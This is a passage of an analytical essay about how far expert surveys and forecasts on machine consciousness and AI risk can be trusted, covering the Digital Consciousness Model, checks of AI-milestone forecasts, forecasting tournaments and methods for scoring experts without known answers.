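Surveys about integrated information theory show how much the form of the question can affect the answers. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the degree that its parts affect one another in ways that can't be reduced to what the parts do separately. In its best-known rival, global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once.

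In 2018 Matthias Michel and colleagues published an informal internet survey with 249 respondents, of whom around 40% were experts in consciousness research. The global workspace was most often chosen as the most promising theory, with about 28%. Among researchers who were not experts in the field, integrated information theory came first, with about 22%.

Five years later, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. News reports had presented it as a leading theory after a widely publicised experiment. The signatories objected that the experiment had not tested the theory's central claims, and that nobody could test them. They also found some of the theory's implications absurd, such as that an idle grid of logic gates could be conscious. Michel and several of his co-authors on the 2018 survey signed the letter.

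Many colleagues were angry. David Chalmers, who co-directed the PhilPapers survey, agreed that the theory had many problems but compared the label to dropping a nuclear bomb on a regional dispute. In 2025, critics restated their case in *Nature Neuroscience*, and the theory's founder, Giulio Tononi, replied there with colleagues. Anil Seth, a co-author of the survey at the consciousness meetings, co-wrote a separate piece that rejected the label.

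The survey and the letter don't contradict each other. Suppose a field has 1,000 members. If 150 call a theory the most promising and a different 124 sign a letter against it, 726 have done neither. When a dozen other theories share the vote, 15% or 20% is enough to put a theory near the top, and many other researchers can still oppose it. The survey and the letter also measured different things, because calling a theory promising is a guess about where it will lead, while calling it pseudoscience is an accusation about how its supporters argue.

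Ratings can also show how much experts dislike a theory. In ratings published in 2026, 13 experts scored the plausibility of 13 views of consciousness from 0 to 10. Integrated information theory averaged 1.9, the second-lowest score. Four experts gave it 0, one gave it 8, and three left it blank. A poll that asked only for first choices would have missed the four zeros. It might not have recorded any votes for the theory either, because the expert who gave it 8 rated three other views just as highly.

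### How 13 opinions became 8%

Those ratings are part of the Digital Consciousness Model, which is meant to estimate the chance that an AI system is conscious without first choosing a theory of consciousness. A team led from the research group Rethink Priorities built the model, and *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The two kinds of expert do different parts of the work.

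First, sixteen people who know AI systems judged how likely it was that the leading language models of 2024 had each of 206 properties, such as keeping an internal model of themselves. Only six went through the full list. A computer then randomly marked each property as present or absent, using the average of their probabilities as the chance that it was present, and repeated this hundreds of times.

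The properties count as evidence for broader features, such as attention or intelligence, and the features count as evidence for or against consciousness. How much each feature counts depends on the "stance", the team's word for a theory or a looser outlook. On the biological stance, for example, likeness to living things matters most, and on the "person-like" stance it matters whether talking to the system feels like talking to a person. The team chose the strength of each link after reading the literature and consulting specialists. A feature that is rare in unconscious systems and strongly supports consciousness multiplies the odds that the system is conscious by about 6.7 if the system has it and by about 0.3 if it doesn't.

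The team starts with a one-in-six probability of consciousness under every stance. After updating on the evidence, it puts the probability for 2024 language models at 2% under the biological stance and 57% under the stance focused on complex thinking. It then pools the 13 results, giving more weight to the stances that the 13 experts found more plausible, and gets 8%.

In a forum post about their 8% estimate, *Digital Consciousness Model Results and Key Takeaways*, arvomm, Clatterbuck and colleagues (2026) write that they "do not endorse these probabilities" and trust the comparisons between systems more. The same method gives humans 85%, chickens 49%, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 0.6%.

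### What the 8% depends on

The experts' ratings make almost no difference, since the result is also 8% when every stance has equal weight. This is because the four stances that raised the probability for language models above one in six have about the same share of the total weight either way. They have 30% with the experts' average ratings and would have 4/13, or 31%, with equal weights.

This happened because the experts disagreed so much that their opinions cancelled out. Ratings of the biological stance, for example, ranged from 0 to 9. One expert's ratings would have given the four favourable stances 15% of the weight, and another's 41%. A panel of 13, recruited by writing to about 30 people, could easily have leaned one way or the other. The ratings would then have mattered, because the stances range from 2% to 57%.

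Turning ratings into weights also involves choices that the experts never made. Experts rated only how plausible they found each stance. The model treats a stance rated 6 as twice as likely to be true as one rated 3, though the rater may not have meant that. It also averages the ratings before converting them to weights, so generous raters have more influence. One expert gave out 80 points and another only 33. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the forum post, suggested a scale that goes down to one in a million, since whole numbers from 0 to 10 can't express very small probabilities. The team replied that few people had used the bottom of the scale, but 21 of the 163 ratings, about one in eight, were zeros.

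The 8% figure also depends on the pooling method. It is the median of all the computer's runs. A weighted average of the 13 stances would be at least 10%, because the stance on complex thinking alone contributes more than five percentage points.

The starting probability has a much larger effect than any of this. The model works with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

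odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

One in six means odds of 1 to 5, or 0.2. The team puts the strength of the evidence on language models at 0.43, a figure it worked out backwards from the model's own results. Multiplying gives odds of about 0.087, which is a probability of 8%. Other starting points lead to very different places:

| Starting probability | After the evidence (approximate) |
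|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 5% |
| One in six | 8% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 90% | 80% |

A biologist who starts with a 1% probability that 2024 AI systems are conscious and a computer scientist who starts with 90% can accept every rating and piece of evidence in the model and still reach opposite conclusions. They would agree only that the evidence should lower both of their estimates somewhat.

Shiller and colleagues say they have no argument for one in six. They chose it partly because it spreads the results out and makes them easy to compare. Derek Shiller, the first author, says in the comments on the post that they would probably have reconsidered it if the results for humans, chickens and ELIZA had all looked implausible. That is a reasonable check, but it makes the model's success with those three weaker evidence than it seems.

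The ranking of the four systems is more robust, since humans came first, then chickens, language models and ELIZA, for every starting probability the team tried. But it depends on the mix of stances, and language models rank above chickens on two of the 13. The list omits panpsychism, which finds consciousness throughout nature, and the view that subjective experience is an illusion. Researchers have proposed more than 200 accounts of consciousness. Comșa notes that a combined estimate still depends on a badly divided set of theories. The model also treats related properties as separate evidence, an error the team compares to Wittgenstein's example of a man who buys a second copy of a newspaper to check the first.

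The 8% figure is also out of date, because it covers models from 2024 and not the later ones that reason at length before they answer. In August 2026 *The Economist* published an analysis that used the same list of properties with newer data.

The team's own choices can matter more than the experts' ratings. The team normally sorts evidence into nine grades of strength, and it tested the model with five instead. The overall pattern stayed similar, but on the global workspace stance, the probability that humans are conscious fell from about 80% to about 40%.

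## Does accuracy on settled questions carry over?

The researchers who estimated the chance of extinction for AI Impacts also predicted when AI would win at poker, fold laundry and prove theorems, and some of those predictions can now be checked. If the people who did well on them also deserve more trust on extinction, the missing track record matters less. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) hoped that short-term predictions could be used in this way. Their respondents expected AI to reach 20 of 32 milestones within ten years, so readers would eventually be able to check how reliable the experts were.

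### Poker, essays and Angry Birds

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 forecasts with what AI had done by 2023. For each milestone, the table gives respondents' median estimate of the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of reaching it. The number in brackets is the error in years, with a plus sign if the forecast was too late.

| Milestone | Reached | Expected in 2016 | Expected in 2022 |
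|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 (0) | 2027 (+8) |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2021 | 2026 (+5) | 2025 (+4) |
| Sort far longer lists of numbers than in training | 2022 | 2021 (−1) | 2027 (+5) |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 (+4) | 2031 (+9) |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 (0) | 2025 (+2) |
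| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | Not by 2023 | 2020 (−3 or worse) | 2024 (not yet due) |

The 2016 respondents look impressive by Alexander's count, which has them placing six milestones too early, six too late, and the history essay exactly right. The essay result depends on the format of the question, though. Alexander used the answers of people who gave dates. When Grace and colleagues combined these with the answers of people who gave percentages, the forecast for the essay was 2026, three years late.

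Levermore (2023) judged that AI had reached 10 of the 2016 survey's 32 milestones by February 2023, when the experts' probabilities implied about nine. He calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for their forecasts (lower is better). The score would have been about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. Levermore also shuffled the forecasts randomly among the milestones once and got 0.31, so the experts apparently knew something about which milestones would come first.

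But the experts didn't know much. Someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance, the share that AI actually reached, would also have scored 0.21 (0.31 × 0.69). Like Anna in the weather example, that person would know only the average. The experts seem to have been more like Carla, with some real knowledge of the order but probabilities far enough off to cancel its value. Anna needs to be told the average, though, and the experts came close to it more than six years ahead. Levermore also rounded their probabilities down, which probably made their score a little worse than they deserved.

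The grading is uncertain too. Respondents estimated when each milestone would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to, but outsiders can only look for public demonstrations. Levermore thought the true number of milestones reached could be from 7 to 15, and he counted the history essay as a miss, while Alexander counted it as a hit. Alexander's tables list speech transcription as achieved in one place and not achieved in another.

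Alexander judges the 2022 survey much more harshly. AI had reached nine milestones by 2023, all earlier than respondents expected, but none could have been late by then because the earliest date in the 2022 forecasts was 2024. Stronger evidence against the forecasts is that eight of the nine milestones arrived when respondents had given them less than a 10% chance of having done so. If all 32 forecasts were well calibrated, only about three milestones should ever arrive that early.

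Even this somewhat overstates the failure, because ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, met five of the milestones at once, so a single surprise counts as five errors. Three others had already been met when the survey went out, including the poker milestone, which respondents expected in 2027 although a program had beaten a World Series champion in 2019. Some respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, but that can't be the whole explanation, because respondents gave similar dates for the tasks that ChatGPT was about to perform.

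Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a distance that sounds reasonable, such as "five years" for something fairly hard, whatever the current year is. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median date moved three years later, which is halfway between the six-year shift expected if everyone did this and the zero shift expected if everyone kept to their original forecasts. To the extent that he is right, the good results of 2016 were partly luck, because "about seven years" happened to be correct for essays in 2016 and would have been wrong in most other years.

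### Novels before theorems

Mathematics produced the largest errors. The Decoder's *A survey of 2778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* reports that respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel around 2030. According to VentureBeat, they expected AI to produce theorems worthy of a top journal in 22 years, or 2045, five years before they expected it to solve a famous open problem. Grace and colleagues describe the novel as coming 20 years before either mathematical result.

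In May 2026 an AI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A mathematician writing in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation", and adds that no earlier AI proof came close to that standard. Paul Erdős raised the problem in 1946, so its solution arguably also meets the survey's milestone for long-standing open problems, although the survey's example, a Millennium Prize problem, suggests a higher bar.

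| Milestone | Survey | Expected | Reached | Forecast too late by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems publishable in top journals | 2016 | 2066 | 2026 | 40 years |
| Theorems publishable in top journals | 2022 | 2037 | 2026 | 11 years |
| Theorems publishable in top journals | 2023 | 2045 | 2026 | 19 years |

The 2023 date pools both question formats, while the earlier ones are medians of the dates that people gave, so the forecast's apparent move from 2037 to 2045 may not be a change of opinion. Pooling would make the 2016 forecast for theorems earlier, at 2059, which is still 33 years late.

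A strict grader could reject 2026 as the date for the theorems milestone. The full wording requires a machine to prove such theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself, whereas Erdős posed the question about unit distances. But respondents were forecasting when the task would be feasible, and even if a grader didn't count the milestone as met until 2030, the 2023 forecast would be 15 years too late.

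Respondents got the order wrong as well as the dates. Even if an AI had written a bestseller on the day the 2023 survey closed, the unit distance result would have followed within three years, not the 15 or 20 they forecast. They may have ranked the tasks by how hard they are for people, since far more people can write a popular novel than can prove a new theorem. However, a computer can check a proof but can't check whether a novel will sell.

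Experts polled in 2025 expected AI to solve famous math problems sooner than the 2023 respondents had. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly polls AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers, along with skilled forecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. In the 2023 survey, the forecast chance didn't reach 50% until 2050, though the panel's question was easier to satisfy because help from AI also counted.

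### Who did better in the tournament

Only AI researchers answered the AI Impacts milestone questions, so there is no comparison group. The persuasion tournament included subject experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups' scores.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The experts had given an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%, to what happened on three standard tests of language models and to the date of a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which the experts had thought 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%.

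On climate technology, both groups erred in the opposite direction, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

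In both fields, the experts had expected more technological progress than the superforecasters had, which made the experts' forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better results on AI may therefore come partly from a general optimism about technology rather than from knowing more about AI. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Despite their record on other questions, the superforecasters in the tournament were no more accurate than subject experts on questions that resolved within three years. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked around the third percentile of the tournament's participants. But individual participants did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

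Predicting no change did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. On such questions, a forecaster who always gives low probabilities looks skilful until one of the events occurs. The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but it did not beat the trend.

The institute also found that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, including extinction, were all close to zero. Agreement among the best forecasters on a high or low figure would have been a reason to move towards it, but they did not agree on one. With only 38 questions, luck explains some of the difference between good and bad scores, which could hide a weak relationship. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. Even a strong correlation would have shown only what accurate short-range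 forecasters believe about extinction, and they could all be wrong.

### Good on benchmarks, worse on the world

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through a newsletter or social media. The respondents were unusually worried about AI and expected it to advance quickly. Half thought machines would be able to do every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad result above 10%.

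| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
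| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The first five rows are benchmarks, fixed sets of test problems. The forecasts for two of them were almost exact, and only the one for Cybench was far off. The outcomes in the last two rows depend on what customers and voters do, and the forecasters missed those by factors of two and three. Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure. But Epoch AI calculates that even with the right figure, people who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19.2 billion.

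The questions about danger fell in between. OpenAI rates how much its models could contribute to several kinds of catastrophe, and the forecasters estimated the chance that each rating would rise during the year. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and only 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category in April.

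People who expected machines to do every task by 2030 were about as accurate over one year as those who expected it later, so the results didn't help decide which group is right about the longer term. Epoch AI offers a possible explanation. Two people can agree on how quickly test scores will rise but disagree about what those scores mean, because one thinks benchmarks leave out most of what makes real work difficult.

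### How the panel changed its mind

By 2026, AI had been advancing faster than forecasters expected for several years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how much the members of the institute's expert panel had changed their forecasts by the eighth round, in April and May. The comparison between rounds covers the size of AI's effect on society by 2040, not the date of any milestone, despite the title. The panel rated that effect on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

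| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, and the gap between the two groups shrank by half. This is consistent with superforecasters having learned from their larger errors on AI, but the averages can't show why anyone moved. The changes are modest. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

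The same round asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, but these dates assume that such a system arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. The experts' overall chance therefore reaches 50% when their conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 is 0.5. They put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s, several years later than their median date of 2050.

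The panel may still be underestimating near-term AI progress. It forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the round opened on 20 April, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the round had closed, a preview of an Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours, so more than four-fifths of the expected rise had happened in under three weeks.

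### Should the record count for extinction?

Accuracy on settled questions may carry over because the same people are judging the same technology. Someone who keeps up with research, thinks in probabilities and changes her mind when she is wrong will presumably do the same when she thinks about extinction. Levermore cites evidence that forecasting skill generalises across topics, and the tournament is partly consistent with this, since both kinds of specialist easily beat the public. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues add that progress in many technologies has been regular over the long run, even where individual breakthroughs were unpredictable. A researcher who has learned how fast AI improves therefore knows something relevant to any forecast about its future.

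However, the settled questions differ from questions about extinction in at least three ways. First, they asked people to forecast less far ahead. Forecasts one year ahead were close on most benchmarks, but some forecasts made ten years ago for mathematics were off by decades. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over short periods also forecast well over long ones.

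Extinction is also a rare event, if it happens at all, and a record of predicting benchmarks that rise every year is little evidence of how well someone can tell a 5% chance from a 0.5% chance. The tournament did include unlikely events, but most of them didn't happen, so we can't use them to tell forecasters who understood the risk from those who always give low numbers.

Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends on how governments, companies and the public respond. The closest settled questions are the two in Epoch AI's review about revenue and public opinion, and forecasters did worse on those than on test scores. Two questions are too few to establish a pattern, and Epoch AI thinks forecasters did worse partly because they had little good data to extrapolate from. Forecasters have far less data of that kind for extinction.

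A record on milestones seems most useful for predicting similar milestones. Experts have often predicted that AI milestones would arrive later than they did, though robotics and video games are exceptions, at least up to 2023. A reader who wants to know when AI will be able to run a laboratory without help should therefore probably move an expert's date earlier. The record doesn't provide a comparable way to correct an expert's estimate of a 5% chance of extinction.

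### Why faster progress needn't mean more danger

It is tempting to apply the correction anyway. If experts underestimated what AI could do, perhaps they underestimated the danger by a similar amount. But a forecast of extinction from AI by some date combines two judgements:

chance of extinction = chance of sufficiently powerful AI by then × chance of extinction if it exists

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance of powerful AI by 2100 and a 4% chance that it would kill everyone if it arrives, so her overall estimate of the risk is 2%. If AI's progress in mathematics convinces her that powerful AI is certain to arrive by then, her overall estimate rises to 4%. It can rise further only if she also raises the 4% figure, and she can't tell from test scores whether she should. If she had already been 95% sure that powerful AI was coming, her overall estimate would hardly move.

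Early arrival could raise the second number by leaving less time to work out how to control AI or to pass laws. It could also lower the number by alarming governments into acting sooner or by giving defenders better tools. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a related disagreement. Some people think that AI able to automate AI research would transform the economy, and others who look at the same measurements doubt it. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, asked eight experts and ten superforecasters for forecasts to find where they disagree.

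Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers came to expect faster progress without raising their estimates of danger. Their forecast date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier. Grace and colleagues found that the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The question assumed that such machines would exist, so the answers reflect only how dangerous respondents thought they would be. Respondents could have been wrong to lower these estimates.

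Some errors about capability matter more for estimating danger than others. OpenAI's increased rating for biological and similar weapons, for example, concerns an ability that someone could use to kill people. Anyone whose low estimate of risk assumed that AI couldn't help make such weapons should now raise it, but those who were relying on laboratories to stop dangerous users, or on weapons being hard to make even with good instructions, have less reason to.

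### A lost bet and a contest without a winner

Consciousness research has far fewer settled questions, and none of them is about machines. The best known was the subject of a bet in 1998, when the neuroscientist Christof Koch wagered David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. Such a signature is a pattern of brain activity that reliably goes with being conscious of something. Koch conceded at a conference in New York in June 2023.

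The bet could be settled because it was about the state of the science. Both men could tell, without knowing what consciousness is, that researchers had not agreed on a signature. For the same reason, Chalmers's win gives little evidence about which systems are conscious. It is some evidence that the science moves more slowly than one of its leaders hoped, but it is only one outcome. Koch did not give up on the idea and offered to make the same bet for another 25 years.

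If his optimism about consciousness research was typical, researchers in that field have expected progress to come too soon, while AI researchers expected their own field to move more slowly than it did. In that case, very capable machines may arrive well before anyone has a test for whether they feel anything.

Some of the evidence presented on the night of the concession came from an experiment that tested integrated information theory and global workspace theory. Supporters of the two theories had agreed in advance on what each predicted, and independent laboratories then tested the predictions by recording the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. The full results appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

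Both theories made some correct predictions and some wrong ones. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image, but the researchers did not find this. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity towards the front of the brain when the image disappeared, but the burst was mostly missing.

The leading supporters of both theories stood by them. To predict what a brain scanner will record from a theory of consciousness, researchers have to add assumptions about which brain areas matter and when they should be active. When a prediction fails, a supporter can drop one of those assumptions and keep the theory. The critics who called integrated information theory pseudoscience dismissed its successes in the experiment on similar grounds, arguing that the predictions didn't follow from the theory alone.

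A clear win for either theory would have been evidence about whether machines can be conscious. Integrated information theory implies that an ordinary digital computer can't be conscious to any significant degree, whatever program it runs, while on global workspace theory the right program might be enough. But the experiment gave experts who were evenly split between the two little reason to favor either.

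## Can experts be scored when no answer will ever arrive?

Researchers may have to wait more than 70 years to score a forecast of extinction by 2100, and they may never be able to score one about machine consciousness. Some therefore test experts on other questions that do have answers. Others score people on how well they predict one another's answers, or skip scoring and see whether people's estimates converge after they argue the question.

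### Weighting experts by a test

The mathematician Roger Cooke set out the best-known method for testing experts, the classical model, in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Organisers have since used it to survey experts on nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets. Each expert answers the survey's main questions and about ten test questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know but she does not. For each quantity, she gives three numbers that she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

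Her three numbers divide the scale into four parts. If she is calibrated, the truth should land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly through bad luck. Here are two experts after ten questions:

| | Truth below her 5% number | Between 5% and 50% | Between 50% and 95% | Above her 95% number | Calibration score |
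|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Second expert | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.014 |

The true value fell outside the second expert's range five times, when it should have done so about once. Experts also get a separate score for narrow ranges, because anyone can capture the true value with a range as wide as zero to a trillion tonnes of volcanic ash. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration score is below a cutoff. Even if the second expert scored twice as high as the first for narrowness, she would get about a thirtieth of the first expert's weight.

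The classical model gives higher scores to experts who know how much they know, and it has a decent record. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested it on 33 studies. The main questions in such studies rarely get an answer, so Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the test questions and checked them on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. The performance-weighted answers were about twice as informative, though somewhat less well calibrated.

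That record shows that people who do well on some test questions tend to do well on others. Organisers have to assume that the question they care about is similar enough to the test questions, and for extinction it is hard to say which test questions would be. In the persuasion tournament, the experts did better than the superforecasters on AI progress and worse on climate technology, so the choice of test would have changed which group got more weight. The experts gave the higher estimate of extinction, so a test on AI would have favoured a higher estimate than a test on climate technology.

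An organiser of a survey on consciousness could ask experts to predict what brain scans will show when people see an image, or how often unresponsive patients turn out to be aware. Scientists check such answers largely against what people report about their own experience. A machine's reports are poor evidence, so an expert who predicted every scan correctly could still be guessing about whether machines are conscious.

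### Scoring an opinion without an answer key

In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Drazen Prelec proposed a way to score opinions without any test questions. Each respondent says what she thinks and also predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. Her answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

information score = log (actual share ÷ geometric mean of the predicted shares)

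The geometric mean is an average based on multiplication. For predictions of 10% and 40% it is 20%, because 0.1 × 0.4 equals 0.2 × 0.2. Suppose a survey asks whether any current AI system is conscious. Respondents predict, on this average, that 20% will say yes and 80% will say no, but 30% say yes. Each yes scores log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and each no scores log(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. Respondents also earn points for accurately predicting the share who give each answer.

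This rewards honesty because people's own opinions are a clue to what others think. Suppose everyone agrees that either 40% or 10% of the field believes in AI consciousness, and that the two are equally likely. Someone who believes in it is more likely to belong to a field with many believers. By Bayes' rule, she should put the chance of the 40% field at 80%, and expect 34% of her colleagues to be believers. A non-believer should expect 22%. The believer therefore expects "yes" to be more common than other people predict on average, which makes it look like the better answer to give. The table gives the average information score each can expect.

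| | If she answers yes | If she answers no |
|---|---|---|
| She believes in AI consciousness | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| She does not | −0.33 | 0.02 |

Both do best by telling the truth. This is guaranteed only if everyone else answers honestly too, the group is large, and people start from the same assumptions about how opinion might divide. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which Prelec's method made people more honest in online surveys.

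Lying is probably a minor problem in surveys on extinction, because a researcher who answers anonymously has little reason to hide her estimate. But an honest "5%" may be a number she picked in ten seconds.

Inferring the true answer from honest ones requires a further assumption. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect most people to say yes. "No" is therefore more common than people predicted, so a rule that picks the surprisingly popular answer is correct when a majority vote is wrong. On questions with known answers, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

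The rule would pick "yes" in the survey on AI consciousness, although 70% said no. That would be reasonable if those who said yes had evidence that the others lacked, as people who know about Harrisburg do. But a minority can also be larger than its colleagues expect because its members keep quiet at work.

In the survey by Dreksler's team, AI researchers overestimated the probability their colleagues gave to conscious AI by 2034, so a similar rule would lean towards the low answers instead. This doesn't show whether the doubters know something the enthusiasts don't or the enthusiasts simply talk more.

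### Paying forecasters to predict each other

In reciprocal scoring, organisers recruit forecasters with good track records, split them into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each forecaster according to how close her forecast comes to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to research the question carefully, she should do best by submitting her own best guess at the truth.

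The scheme could also reward forecasters who all skip the work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. Each can write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Nobody gains by changing her answer alone, so three answers of 0 are as stable as three answers of 500 million. The low-effort solutions disappear if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the serious modelling, and that serious modelling leads everyone to the same number.

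A forecaster may also know something the other team doesn't, and the payment then encourages her to ignore it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding the same article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%.

Errors that everyone shares are harder to deal with. In the mathematical model, each forecaster gets a clue that is right on average, so the mistakes cancel out. If everyone's clues were ten times too high because they had all read the same reports, the two teams of forecasters would match just as well and collect the same prizes.

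In June 2021 the team tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online. They forecast the answers to ten questions about topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of that month, so the researchers could compare the forecasts with the outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups and offered five $100 prizes in each. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions. The accuracy scores below measure error relative to the control group, so lower scores are better.

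| Group | People | Basis for prizes | Median accuracy score | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | Lottery | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Ordinary scoring | 423 | Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | Closeness to the superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | Closeness to the outcome | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

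People who tried to match the superforecasters (reciprocal scoring) were about as accurate as people who tried to match reality (ordinary scoring), and both groups were more accurate than the control group. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring (−0.51 against −0.61) on a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts.

This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder. But few participants could have had reason to think superforecasters were badly wrong about the price of oil three weeks ahead, whereas some experts do think superforecasters are badly wrong about the risk of extinction from AI. An expert who believes that risk is 10%, but expects the superforecasters to say 0.4%, will earn more by writing 0.4%.

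A second study shows how forecasters can agree and still be wrong. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many American deaths from COVID-19 each of 13 policies would prevent. Nobody can observe what a policy would have done had the government adopted it, so the researchers used reciprocal scoring. The two teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83.

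They also forecast deaths without any new policy, which people could later compare with the official count. Their combined median was 280,000 for 2020 and 110,000 for 2021. The actual figures were just under 379,000 for 2020 and 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021. The policy ranking may still be sound, since it depends on differences between forecasts, but similar rankings from the two teams can't establish that. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants admitted that they had sometimes reported answers that differed from their exact beliefs, typically by a small amount.

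Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, want to use such scores alongside ordinary accuracy scores. They argue that even modest gains, limited to planning one to five years ahead, would save many lives in expectation. This is a more limited claim than saying the scores identify who is right about 2100.

### A share of votes, or a probability?

When a survey asks people to predict opinions, its results are easy to misreport. In 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked members what percentage of the panel would, at that date, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose "rapid" and 28% would choose "slow".

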